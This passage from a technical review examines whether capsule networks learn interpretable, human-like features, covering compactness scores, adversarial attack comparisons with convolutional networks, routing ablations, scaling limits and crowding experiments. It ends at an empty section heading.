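The choice of range affects CapsNet too. A step of 0.25 may cover only part of the range of values an entry takes on real images, or exceed it. Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, derived the range from the smallest and largest activations they recorded. They studied several capsule networks on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. They concluded that the representations may be less disentangled (less neatly divided into separate properties) and less closely tied to parts and wholes than the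 literature commonly claims.

The test can also miss overlaps between entries. If two entries both control the width of a digit, changing either one alone gives a clean change in width, so each seems to be the network's measure of width, though neither is. In *iCaps*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) identify this kind of overlap as a weakness of class capsules, which also hold information irrelevant to the class. Finding such overlaps requires running the test in the other direction, by changing the image and seeing which entries respond.

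### The compactness score

Gu and colleagues designed a score for this reverse test. They take an image, make versions of it that differ in one property, such as rotation, and record the vector of the correct class for each version. They then compute the variance of each entry across the versions and divide it by the sum of all the variances. This gives 16 shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1. The compactness score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of these shares from a uniform distribution, in which every share is 1/16:

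C = Σ_d p_d · ln(16 p_d).

If only one entry responds to the rotation, its share is 1 and the score is ln 16 ≈ 2.77, the maximum. If two entries respond equally, the score is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If all 16 respond equally, it is 0. The table gives the average scores on MNIST.

| Property | CNN+R type | CNN+CR type | CNN+CR type with squashing | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
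| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal slant | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical slant | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

The network with squashing has the highest score for every property. For vertical shifts, it scores 0.3192 and CapsNet scores 0.0464. Both scores are far below 2.77, the score when one entry has all the variance. A score of C corresponds to variance spread evenly over 16 · e^(−C) entries, which is about 11.6 entries for the network with squashing and 15.3 for CapsNet, so neither comes close to having one entry for vertical position.

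Gu and colleagues call the network with squashing a convolutional network, but also write that it is equivalent to CapsNet without routing. Its lead over CapsNet is therefore evidence against routing, not against capsules as a whole. Comparing CapsNet with the CNN+CR type is closer to what Qin and colleagues did. In Gu and colleagues' MNIST results, CapsNet scores higher than CNN+CR for four of the six properties, though its lead for rotation is tiny. In their Fashion-MNIST results, it scores lower for five of the six, and no network scores above 0.0233 for any property. Qin and colleagues drew their evidence of human-like errors from Fashion-MNIST, where CapsNet's pose parameters are no easier to name than those of its convolutional control.

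A vector can contain the information and still get a low score. Suppose a capsule has two entries, and slanting a digit moves its vector from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5). Both entries change by 0.1, so the score is 0, even though the vector moves along a single direction that measures slant. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, only one entry would change, and the score would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two entries.

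CapsNet's training loss is the same for both sets of axes. If any rotation R of one class capsule's 16-dimensional space turns every vote for that class, the sum of the votes turns with them and keeps its length. The agreement between output and vote is also unchanged, because (Rv) · (Rû) = v · û, so routing assigns the same weights. The first layer of the reconstruction network can undo the rotation, so the network can draw the same picture. The rotated network then gives the same answers and reconstructions and has the same loss, but each entry in its capsule stands for a different mixture of properties. Some entries may match properties that people can name, but the loss does not require them to.

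Designers who want each entry to represent one property therefore have to add something that rewards this. Jung and colleagues added a separate disentanglement method and a penalty on overlapping concepts. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) describes beta-CapsNet, which limits how much information the capsules can carry, but still treats disentangled capsules as an open problem.

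### Images that a class capsule responds to most

Perturbation tests that use a decoder may reveal more about the decoder than about the classifier. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, avoided this problem with activation maximisation, the method that Peer and colleagues had used on their own capsule networks. A program searches for the image that maximises

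a(x) − R(x),

where a(x) is the network's output for the chosen class and R(x) a penalty on unnatural images. In practice, Punjabi and colleagues kept pixel values between 0 and 1 and smoothed the image with a median filter after every 100 steps.

Researchers trained the 2017 CapsNet on MNIST with and without the reconstruction loss, along with the original convolutional baseline, and generated 100 images per class from each network. For the digit 6, all the images from the capsule network trained with the reconstruction loss showed a loop at the bottom and a tail curving upwards. Without that loss, noise covered most of the shape. The convolutional network's images of a 6 showed only vague oblong forms in the lower half. For the digit 1, its images showed little more than vertical lines, while the capsule network trained with the reconstruction loss produced more varied versions of the digit.

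These pictures seem to contradict Peer and colleagues, who strongly activated class capsules with a few scattered bright pixels. The median filter may explain part of the difference. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which erases isolated bright pixels, so the search could hardly have ended with an image made of specks. The images by Punjabi and colleagues show what the capsule responds to among fairly smooth images, but it may also respond strongly to images that mean nothing to people. Punjabi and colleagues used the same filter for every network, so the contrast between the networks still needs an explanation.

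Reconstruction training is the most likely explanation, because the reconstruction loss alone made a large difference among the capsule networks. Punjabi and colleagues did not train a convolutional network with a reconstruction loss, although they recommend it as a next step. Their comparison therefore cannot show that capsules produce clearer images than a network like CNN+CR would.

Their accuracy figures also suggest that reconstruction training matters more than routing. Strong reconstruction training lowered the error of networks with routing from 0.39% to 0.28%. Adding routing to networks with strong reconstruction training lowered it only from 0.33% to 0.28%, or five fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits. Without reconstruction training, routing slightly increased the error.

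They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to measure how evenly the capsule vectors vary across directions over the whole test set. Reconstruction training spread the variation over more directions, and routing had a smaller effect. Punjabi and colleagues treat this spread as a good sign, whereas Gu and colleagues want variation to be concentrated. The two measures are compatible, because a capsule with 16 independent properties, one per entry, would spread its total variation widely and still change only one entry when one property changed.

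In their last experiment, they changed a capsule vector along one of these directions and searched for an image that would produce the new vector, so the result does not depend on the reconstruction network's drawing. Moving along the direction of greatest variation destroyed the digit, perhaps because this direction mostly reflects the vector's length and therefore the class. Moving along the second direction reproduced changes of scale, vertical position and thickness with some distortion. Rotation worked poorly. When they tried to rotate a 2 one way, only its tail turned, and when they tried the other way, only its top did. They suggest that the training digits varied too little in rotation for the capsules to encode it.

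This is better evidence than the original perturbation test that capsules encode visible properties, because it concerns the classifier itself. It also fits the rotation argument above, since the changes needed several entries at once. Punjabi and colleagues acknowledge that single entries may not control single properties.

### Pose matrices and active capsules

Matrix capsules store pose separately from the probability that an object is present, which might make the pose easier to interpret. In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas trained such a network with a reconstruction network on MNIST. The capsule network reached 97% accuracy, and they had difficulty matching the performance Hinton and colleagues reported.

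Bondarenko and colleagues changed each of the 16 entries of a class capsule's pose matrix by up to 0.3. Some entries changed several properties of the whole digit at once. Others changed one part of it, such as the curve in the top line of a 7, the length of the bottom curve of a 5 or the gap at the top of a 4. People can describe these changes, but they are not changes of pose in the ordinary sense of position and angle. The researchers therefore consider the word "pose" misleading, and they suspect that what the entries encode depends heavily on the training data.

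The researchers then looked for capsules that respond to particular classes. In the class layer, the capsule for the correct digit had the highest average activation, as expected. In the layers below, the averages were so similar for all ten digits that the researchers could not identify capsules for recognisable parts of a particular digit. Activation alone was therefore a poor guide to why the network chose a class.

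The routing weights were more useful. Bondarenko and colleagues ranked capsules by how unevenly they sent their output to the next layer. When they masked the capsules that sent it most evenly, removing 14%, 42% and 58% of the input capsules at three successive layers, accuracy fell from 97% to 91%. The ranking had found capsules that the network could largely do without. However, a network with spare capacity may tolerate many kinds of removal, so masking the same number of capsules at random would show whether the routing weights were responsible. A capsule can also be important to the network without representing a part that people would recognise.

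*On Learning and Learned Data Representation by Capsule Networks* (2018) reports a result in favour of capsules. The tests used images generated by known shifts, so the researchers knew the data manifold. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, a two-dimensional map of the capsule network's intermediate layers matched the arrangement of those shifts much better than a convolutional network's map did. The capsule representations were also easier to adapt to new tasks. This suggests that capsules can organise simple geometric changes well, even if individual vector entries do not correspond to those changes.

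### Adversarial robustness

The title of Gu and colleagues' study claims that a capsule network is "not more robust" than a convolutional one, but their experiments do not cover adversarial robustness. They left it out because they thought it difficult to reach a firm conclusion while new attacks and defences keep overtaking each other. Their results apply to affine changes, overlapping digits and the compactness of representations. A network could do worse in all three respects, and an attacker might still need to make larger or more visible changes to fool it.

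In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, Gu (2022) nevertheless attributes both adversarial examples and the difficulty of explaining a network's answers to one cause, the difference between the features that networks use and those that people use. He also writes that researchers proposed capsule networks to obtain features "more aligned with human perception", the phrase Qin and colleagues used for their finding. On this view, the ablations and the attacks bear on the same question but test different consequences of the difference in features.

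These tests also narrow down what could explain the gap between CapsNet and CNN+CR in Qin and colleagues' attacks. Routing is a weak candidate because it changes little in most of them. Squashing, together with using vector length as the class score, is a stronger candidate because it had the clearest effect on the pose parameters. It might also explain why some attacked house numbers looked like zeros.

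The CNN+CR variant with squashing would be a good test of this explanation. Researchers could train it on SVHN, run the same reconstructive attack on it, CapsNet and the plain CNN+CR, and ask people to label every successful attack. If the variant's house numbers turned into zeros as often as CapsNet's, routing would not be needed for the effect. If the plain CNN+CR's house numbers also turned into zeros much less often, the cause would be the squashing function, the length-based class score or the loss that goes with them.

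## Stronger attacks and larger images

Attacks changed CapsNet's classifications less often than those of the convolutional controls, and some of the altered images it misclassified had come to resemble the target class. Both results come from small images and depend on how well the attack searches for changes. A stronger attack might cause misclassification with changes that people cannot see, and CapsNet's advantage might not carry over to larger or more varied photographs.

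### Four attacks on four datasets

In 2018, Hinton and colleagues reported that their matrix capsules resisted simple white-box attacks such as FGSM better than a convolutional network did. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, found that this resistance does not hold for all attacks. They trained one capsule network with dynamic routing and one convolutional network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On clean images, the two networks' accuracy differed by at most 0.25 percentage points on each dataset.

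They set no bound on the perturbation and instead measured how large it had to be. One of their attacks was the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), aimed at a random wrong class. The other three work as follows:

- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the closest class boundary, and repeats this until the answer changes.
- The boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from noise that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping the answer wrong.
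- The universal attack builds a single pattern to add to many images. Michels and colleagues stopped once the network's accuracy fell below 50%.

The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. A larger number means a more robust network.

| Dataset | CW | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
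| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The capsule network was more robust than the convolutional network to all four attacks on MNIST, but less robust to three of the four on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which network was more robust depended on the attack. Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks are not more robust in general, and that it is hard to say which architecture is more vulnerable.

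They also report that people could see the universal perturbations, but not the changes that CW, DeepFool and the boundary attack made to fool the capsule networks. The networks therefore changed their answers where people would not, which means they are sensitive to image changes that people are not. However, none of these attacks tried to keep the reconstruction error low, so a reconstruction-based detector might have flagged many of the images.

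In a two-dimensional map, the universal perturbations for capsule networks clustered separately from those for convolutional networks. The two architectures seem to respond to different patterns, but the map does not show which patterns are closer to the ones people use.

### Misleading gradients

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, because the search may miss it. Suppose an image has a single value, x = 0, and a network changes its answer when x rises above 0.02. If the loss near 0 increases slightly as x falls, an attack that follows the gradient will lower x. With a bound of 0.03, the attack ends at −0.03 and fails. The network looks robust at that bound, though raising x to just over 0.02 would have changed its answer.

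Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: an operation in the network may have no correct gradient, the defence may add randomness, or the network may repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks almost to nothing or becomes extremely large.

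Dynamic routing is a repeated computation, since the output of each iteration determines the weights for the next. This makes it plausible that routing misleads attackers, but three iterations are a short chain, so the repetition alone does not show that it does.

The DeepFool results suggest that something in the capsule networks interfered with that attack. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, while CW had to reach a particular one, so DeepFool should need smaller changes. It did on all four convolutional networks, but on the capsule networks it needed larger changes than CW for MNIST (2.02 against 1.82), Fashion-MNIST (0.55 against 0.50) and SVHN (0.80 against 0.60). DeepFool evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked. The comparison is slightly rough because the averages come from different random samples of test images.

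The boundary attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients. Under that attack, the capsule network had an advantage only on MNIST, and only a small one. The capsule networks' lead was largest under the universal attack, which does use gradients. Yet Michels and colleagues found that the smaller universal perturbations computed on the convolutional networks transferred well to the capsule networks. This suggests that attacking the capsule networks directly had produced larger perturbations than necessary.

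Qin and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They ran their attacks until they converged, so too few steps are unlikely to explain the failures. They also raised the bound on changes to the image, and the success rate reached 100% once the bound exceeded 50/255, or about 0.2. An attacker allowed to change the image that much should always succeed, so a lower rate would have suggested that the gradients were useless.

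The second check cannot have covered every experiment, because targeted PGD on MNIST succeeded against CapsNet in only 86% of cases at a bound of 0.3 (about 77/255). The checks also do not rule out gradients that are usable but often point the wrong way. An attack can converge because it is stuck, and one that succeeds at a large bound may still miss adversarial examples within a small one.

### An attack designed for capsules

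Gu and colleagues tested this possibility in their study of the vote attack, which targets the capsules' votes instead of the final output, so the gradient doesn't pass through routing. They compared ResNet-18 with a capsule network that used ResNet-18 to compute its primary capsules. The transformation matrices added about 1.3 million parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD, with perturbations bounded at 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN.

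| Dataset and training | ResNet-18 | Capsule network, output attacked | Capsule network, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 43.9 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| SVHN, standard | 0.1 | 34.8 | 8.1 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 36.1 | 33.4 | 30.4 |

With standard training, the capsule network seemed to classify 17.3% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. At least 12.5 of those percentage points were due to the attack failing, because the vote attack fooled the same network within the same bound. On SVHN, such failures accounted for at least 26.7 of 34.8 points. Most of the apparent robustness is therefore not evidence about the quality of the network's features.

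The vote attack also makes reconstruction-based detection less reliable. Its images look much like those from the ordinary attack, and its perturbations are usually similar in size, so more visible changes do not explain its success.

After standard training, the capsule network still has a small advantage over ResNet-18, but Gu and colleagues call it "too early" to conclude that capsule networks are more robust, since theirs has more parameters and a better attack might lower its accuracy further. With adversarial training, the two networks are nearly equal on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 is more than five points ahead on SVHN. Adding the vote attack to the training narrows the SVHN gap to about one point. ResNet-18 also remains about two to four points more accurate on clean images after adversarial training.

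Gu and colleagues also looked at how an ordinary attack changes the votes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, most votes for the correct class pointed roughly the same way as that class's output. Under attack, most were almost at right angles to it and contributed little. The votes for the strongest wrong class became longer, and routing gave them more weight. Requiring the parts to agree is a weak safeguard, because an attacker can make them agree on the wrong class.

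### Deeper capsule networks

*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) was more favourable to capsules. It compared four networks: the 2017 CapsNet, the deeper DeepCaps, a convolutional network as deep as DeepCaps, and ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-18. It tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs that *CapsAttacks* (2019) had already used to attack a capsule network. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

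| Dataset | Bound | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

DeepCaps also did better than the convolutional network of equal depth on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Marchisio and colleagues take this as evidence that capsules help more as images become more complex. Michels and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the capsule network doing best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different capsule designs, and results for one design don't reliably apply to another. Even in *RobCaps*, the 2017 CapsNet resisted PGD better than DeepCaps did on MNIST.

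The CIFAR-10 result is also weaker as evidence of human-like features than as a comparison with ResNet20. Changes of at most 0.005, little more than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, lowered DeepCaps' accuracy from 91.5% to 37.5%. A person would not notice changes that small.

Marchisio and colleagues also used the CW attack, which needed larger changes to fool the capsule networks than the convolutional ones. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the change was 0.34 for DeepCaps, 0.23 for the convolutional network of equal depth and 0.12 for ResNet20. But they stopped the attack after at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. With so few iterations, the result depends heavily on how quickly the attack makes progress, and small or misleading gradients would slow it down. They did not try an attack that bypasses routing.

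Adversarial training raised the length for DeepCaps on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.84. This gain is much larger than the difference between DeepCaps and ResNet20, although the convolutional networks did not receive the same training.

Marchisio and colleagues tested routing, and their results complicate the explanation that Gu and colleagues proposed. If routing were the main obstacle for an attacker, a network without it should be easier to fool. But when Marchisio and colleagues trained DeepCaps with a single routing iteration, CW fooled it less often, 74.0% of the time instead of 86.8% on MNIST and 84.1% instead of 98.8% on GTSRB. Under PGD on MNIST, routing helped slightly. They conclude that routing contributes little to robustness, and Gu writes in his 2022 thesis that routing can even harm it. For DeepCaps, the obstacle may lie in the squashing function or another part that remains without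 routing.

### Routing against equal and random weights

Routing might still help a network recognise objects in varied photographs, even if it contributes little to robustness. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* tested this with five routing methods on CIFAR-10. Each network extracted features with ResNet-34 and had one capsule layer on top. The comparison networks either gave every connection an equal weight or drew each weight at random between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

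| Routing method | Equal weights | Random weights | 3 iterations | 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing, 2017 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| EM routing | 93.0 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Optimisation-based | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Group-equivariant | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Attention-based | 93.2 | 93.1 | 70.3 | 42.6 |

Only the group-equivariant method did better with routing, and the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. On smallNORB, the set of photographs of toys taken from many angles, no method beat both alternatives either. One of the main reasons for designing capsules was to handle changes of viewpoint.

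More iterations hurt because routing reinforces its own choices. In each round, it multiplies a weight by the exponential of that connection's agreement and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

cᵢⱼ ← cᵢⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ cᵢₖ exp(aᵢₖ).

Suppose a capsule starts with equal weights for two classes, and its agreement stays at 0.5 with one and 0.3 with the other. Each round of routing multiplies the ratio between the weights by exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. The larger weight is about 0.65 after three rounds, 0.88 after ten and almost 1 after fifty. In a real network the process is usually faster, since the favoured class's output also moves towards the capsule's vote. Repeated rounds therefore turn a slight preference into a near-complete assignment to one class, even when the image leaves it unclear which object a part belongs to.

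The researchers also regrouped the neurons into capsules arbitrarily, kept the new grouping fixed, and saw no harm to learning. If the numbers in each capsule together described one object or part, breaking up the groups should have harmed learning. Adding more capsule layers did not improve the results.

In *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* (2021), Yang, Li and Yu also argue that routing by agreement can lead a network away from the best solution. They propose a replacement that directly optimises how well the class capsules separate the classes, and report competitive accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

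### Inactive capsules and the cost of size

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* tests whether capsule networks build a tree of parts and wholes for each image. The researchers trained 121 capsule architectures on AffNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no sign of such trees.

In their main AffNIST network, all 16 primary capsules were active for every image. A capsule that represents a part should be inactive when that part is absent, so these capsules did not represent parts in that sense. The lengths of the capsule vectors also changed when the researchers rotated, shifted or rescaled a digit. By design, only their directions should have changed, because the digit was still present.

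In the higher layers, many capsules had stopped responding to any image. In the last layer before the output, 63% of them were inactive in this way. The cause lies in how the transformation matrices learn. For a capsule with output u and vote û = Wu, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the matrix W is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂û) uᵀ.

If a capsule's output u is close to zero, so is the gradient for its matrix W, and the matrix hardly changes. The gradient that reaches the capsule depends on the size of W, so a capsule with a short output and small matrices gets almost no gradient that could make it active again. The output capsules don't have this problem because the margin loss acts on them directly.

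The problem gets worse as routing layers are added. On CIFAR-10, the best capsule network with one routing layer was 78% accurate, and the best with two was 79% accurate. The best with four reached 69%, and the best with six reached 43%. By contrast, Gu notes that ResNets, which are conventional networks, can have more than 100 layers and still train well.

The researchers write that equal weights keep all the capsules in use and so give better accuracy than routing. Their AffNIST results support this, with 92% for equal weights and 88% for routing in the best network. But on CIFAR-10, routing did at least as well as equal weights in every network they list, and some deep networks with equal weights hardly learned. One network with four routing layers reached 66% with routing and 13% with equal weights. This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 results for a single capsule layer on ResNet-34, so the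 value of routing seems to depend on the rest of the network.

Capsule networks are also hard to scale to larger images, because the number of transformation matrices grows with both the number of primary capsules and the number of classes. On MNIST, these matrices have about 1.5 million parameters. A 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph would give 104 × 104 × 32 = 346,112 primary capsules, and with 1,000 classes the layer would need about 44 billion parameters.

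Designers can avoid this by using more convolutional layers to reduce the number of primary capsules, as these researchers did. That keeps the computation manageable but doesn't prevent capsules from becoming inactive. The best ImageNet accuracy they cite is 60.07% for a capsule network, a 2019 design with a different form of routing, and 90.02% for a convolutional network. They think CapsNet most likely can't be scaled beyond toy examples, though their experiments cover dynamic routing and not every capsule design.

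### Rebuilding a whole scene

Even a capsule network that classified large photographs well would have trouble reconstructing them. On MNIST, a class vector with 16 entries has to describe 784 pixel values, or 49 per entry. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, or 9,408 per entry for a vector of the same length.

This weakens the test for a mismatch between an image and its predicted class. Suppose the object fills a tenth of a photograph, and the reconstruction is typically wrong by 0.1 per pixel value because it cannot reproduce the details of the scene. If an attack changes the predicted class, the network might draw the wrong object and raise the error to 0.2 in that tenth of the picture. The typical error over the whole photograph is then

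√(0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.114,

only 14% higher than before. Clean photographs with busy backgrounds could easily have errors that large, so a threshold that lets 95% of clean images pass would probably let this one pass too.

The background capsules in Qin and colleagues' later system can reconstruct part of the scene, but they also weaken the link between the reconstruction and the predicted class. The more of a photograph these capsules reconstruct, the less an attacker needs to make the object look like the target class.

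## Comparisons with human vision beyond adversarial attacks

Attacks on two networks produce two different sets of images. Vision scientists more often choose their images in advance and show the same ones to people and networks, so they can compare errors or reliance on shape and texture. Other researchers start from a network's internal activity and test whether people share its invariances. Of the studies below, only those on grouping and reconstruction included capsule networks.

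### Crowding and uncrowding

Objects that are easy to identify alone become hard to identify among neighbours, especially away from the centre of gaze. Vision scientists call this crowding. In a 2016 experiment by Mauro Manassi and others, the target was a vernier, a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a small sideways offset. People could easily report the direction of the offset when they saw the vernier alone, but a square around it made the task much harder. Adding more squares on both sides made it easier again, an effect called uncrowding. When stars replaced some of the squares, the task became hard again.

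In uncrowding, the layout of the whole row seems to matter. The effect is difficult to explain if the visual system only mixes the target with nearby shapes, because more shapes should then cause more interference. One explanation is that people group the identical squares into a single object and separate it from the vernier.

In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (2020), Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues tested whether capsule networks behave the same way. Their network had two convolutional layers, a layer of primary capsules that each covered an area about the size of one shape, and a final layer with one type of capsule for verniers and one for each of six shapes. The training images showed a vernier or a group of one, three or five identical shapes, but never both. The network learned to identify the shape, count the shapes and report the vernier's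 offset.

They then tested ten trained networks on verniers surrounded by shapes. For each row of five shapes, they subtracted the accuracy with only the central shape present from the accuracy with the whole row. For example, a network that reported the offset correctly 60% of the time with one square and 80% with five would score +20 points, which indicates uncrowding. The scores were generally positive for identical shapes and zero or negative for alternating ones, as in people.

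In a few exceptions, rows of alternating shapes also produced uncrowding. The network's reconstructions suggest that it confused the two shapes, such as diamonds and stars, and so treated the row as one group. The reconstructions also support the grouping explanation in the ordinary cases. With a single square, the reconstructions of both the square and the vernier were poor, and sometimes the vernier had the wrong offset. With five squares, the squares and the vernier were both clear. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the vernier and the single square end up in the same capsule, which cannot represent two objects well.

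### Alternative explanations of the crowding result

Doerig and colleagues replaced the capsule layers with three alternatives that had the same number of neurons. One was an ordinary fully connected layer, another added connections within that layer, and the last added feedback to the layer below. The two networks with added connections repeated their computation as many times as the capsule network repeated its routing. All three networks learned the training tasks, but none showed uncrowding, so repeating a computation is not enough to produce it.

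The comparison is weakened by a difference in how the vernier offset was decoded. In the capsule network, a small decoder used only the vernier capsule. The other networks had no separate group of units for the vernier, so their decoders used the whole last layer. Doerig and colleagues argue that this did not handicap the other networks, since they performed well in training. But every vernier in training appeared alone, so these decoders never learned to ignore the activity that surrounding shapes added to the last layer in the test.

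A separate readout cannot be the whole explanation, because the capsule network had one and still showed crowding with a single square, but it might be necessary. A convolutional network with one group of units per class, like Qin and colleagues' CNN+CR, would have the separate readout without the routing.

Training also contributed to the result. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that they taught the networks which shapes belong together, because the training groups always contained identical shapes. People learn to group things from ordinary experience. The result therefore shows that a capsule network can use grouping rules in a human-like way once it has them, but not that it would discover them. Doerig and colleagues expect training on natural photographs to provide suitable rules, but considered that routing would require too much computation for this.

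### Viewing time and routing iterations

If grouping takes people several processing steps, uncrowding should take time. Doerig and colleagues tested this with five observers, who looked at a cross while a vernier appeared 5 degrees to its right for 20 to 640 milliseconds. The vernier had either a vertical line or a drawing of a cuboid on each side. The inner edge of each cuboid was the same vertical line at the same distance, so the parts nearest the vernier were identical in both conditions.

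The researchers measured the smallest offset whose direction each observer could report correctly 75% of the time. Both kinds of neighbour caused crowding at very short viewing times. Crowding from cuboids lasted for up to about 100 milliseconds and then decreased, while longer viewing helped much less with lines. The difference between the conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.003), although the sample was small, with only five people.

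Doerig and colleagues then trained 50 capsule networks with eight routing iterations and tested them with between one and eight. They excluded networks that performed almost perfectly or near chance with both kinds of neighbour, which left 43. More iterations reduced errors with cuboids but had little effect with lines, similar to the effect of viewing time.

Some of this improvement could arise simply because a network trained with eight iterations has not learned to work with one. The line condition partly controls for this, since a general disruption should have affected it too. Training separate networks with one iteration would be a more convincing control, because their matrices could adapt to the lack of routing.

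The uncrowding result is stronger evidence for routing than the earlier ablations. It also fits Gu and colleagues' finding that routing helps CapsNet with overlapping digits, since both tasks require separating objects that interfere with each other. But it does little to support Qin and colleagues' claim about features. The capsule networks in their labelling study used only one routing iteration, so they lacked the repeated routing that seems to produce uncrowding. The crowding test also measures how a network separates objects, not which properties it uses to recognise a shirt or a zero.

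### Reconstruction as feedback

CapsNet reconstructs an image only after choosing a class. *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2022) instead uses the reconstruction to change the network's answer. A later version of the study, *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2024), names the model ORA (Object Reconstruction-guided Attention) and compares it with people.

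ORA is closely related to CapsNet. It has one 16-entry vector for each digit, uses the squashing function and the margin loss, and learns to reconstruct its input. When it classifies an image, it repeats these steps:

1. It reconstructs the image from the digit vector with the greatest length.
2. It makes a mask from the pixels in the reconstruction that are brighter than 0.1.
3. It suppresses everything in the input outside the mask and classifies the result again.

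The process stops when the network is confident enough in one class, or after five passes. In one example, ORA first classified a noisy 3 as a 5. The mask removed some of the noise, and the network then classified the digit as a 3.

Within each pass, ORA also adjusts its routing weights according to the reconstructions. The weight from feature i to digit j is

cᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ,

where bᵢⱼ measures agreement, as in CapsNet, and rᵢⱼ is higher when the reconstruction of digit j is closer to the input. A feature therefore contributes less to a digit that explains the image badly.

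Ahn and colleagues trained ORA and several other networks on clean MNIST digits and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption from Corrupted MNIST (MNIST-C). They report separate results for corruptions that keep the digit's overall shape but add noise, blur or occlusion. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | All corruptions | Shape-preserving corruptions |
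|---|---|---|
| ORA, 18-layer encoder | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| ORA, two-layer encoder | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Convolutional network, 18 layers | 81.9 | 86.4 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| CapsNet | 75.1 | 81.9 |

CapsNet did worst on both measures. Qin and colleagues had also found that CapsNet made more errors on corrupted digits than its convolutional controls did, though by a much smaller margin. Ahn and colleagues conclude that learning to reconstruct does not by itself make a network robust.

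Feedback helped greatly with the deeper encoder (the layers that extract features from the image), but hardly at all with the shallow one. With two-layer encoders, the convolutional network did slightly better over all corruptions, while ORA did slightly better on the shape-preserving ones. Part of ORA's advantage in the deeper pair came from the convolutional network overfitting to the clean digits. Removing the spatial mask from the deeper ORA lowered accuracy by more than six points. Removing the adjustment of the routing weights did not significantly change accuracy, but ORA then needed more passes to reach an answer.

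Robustness to attacks did not bring robustness to these corruptions. In published results that Ahn and colleagues cite, two adversarially trained networks reached 80.1% and 78.9% on MNIST-C, and Schott and colleagues' generative classifier reached 82.5%. The plain two-layer network scored higher than all three. People can still read most of the corrupted digits, so defending a network against small worst-case changes does not ensure that it is unaffected by everything that people ignore.

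ORA can also classify photographs into 16 everyday categories. The researchers used a segmentation program to find the object's outline and trained ORA to reconstruct only the pixels inside it. On heavily corrupted images, ORA was on average more than seven percentage points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, although the ResNet-50 did as well or slightly better with some kinds of blur and with pixelation. The researchers trained each network only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

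### Reaction times and plausible errors

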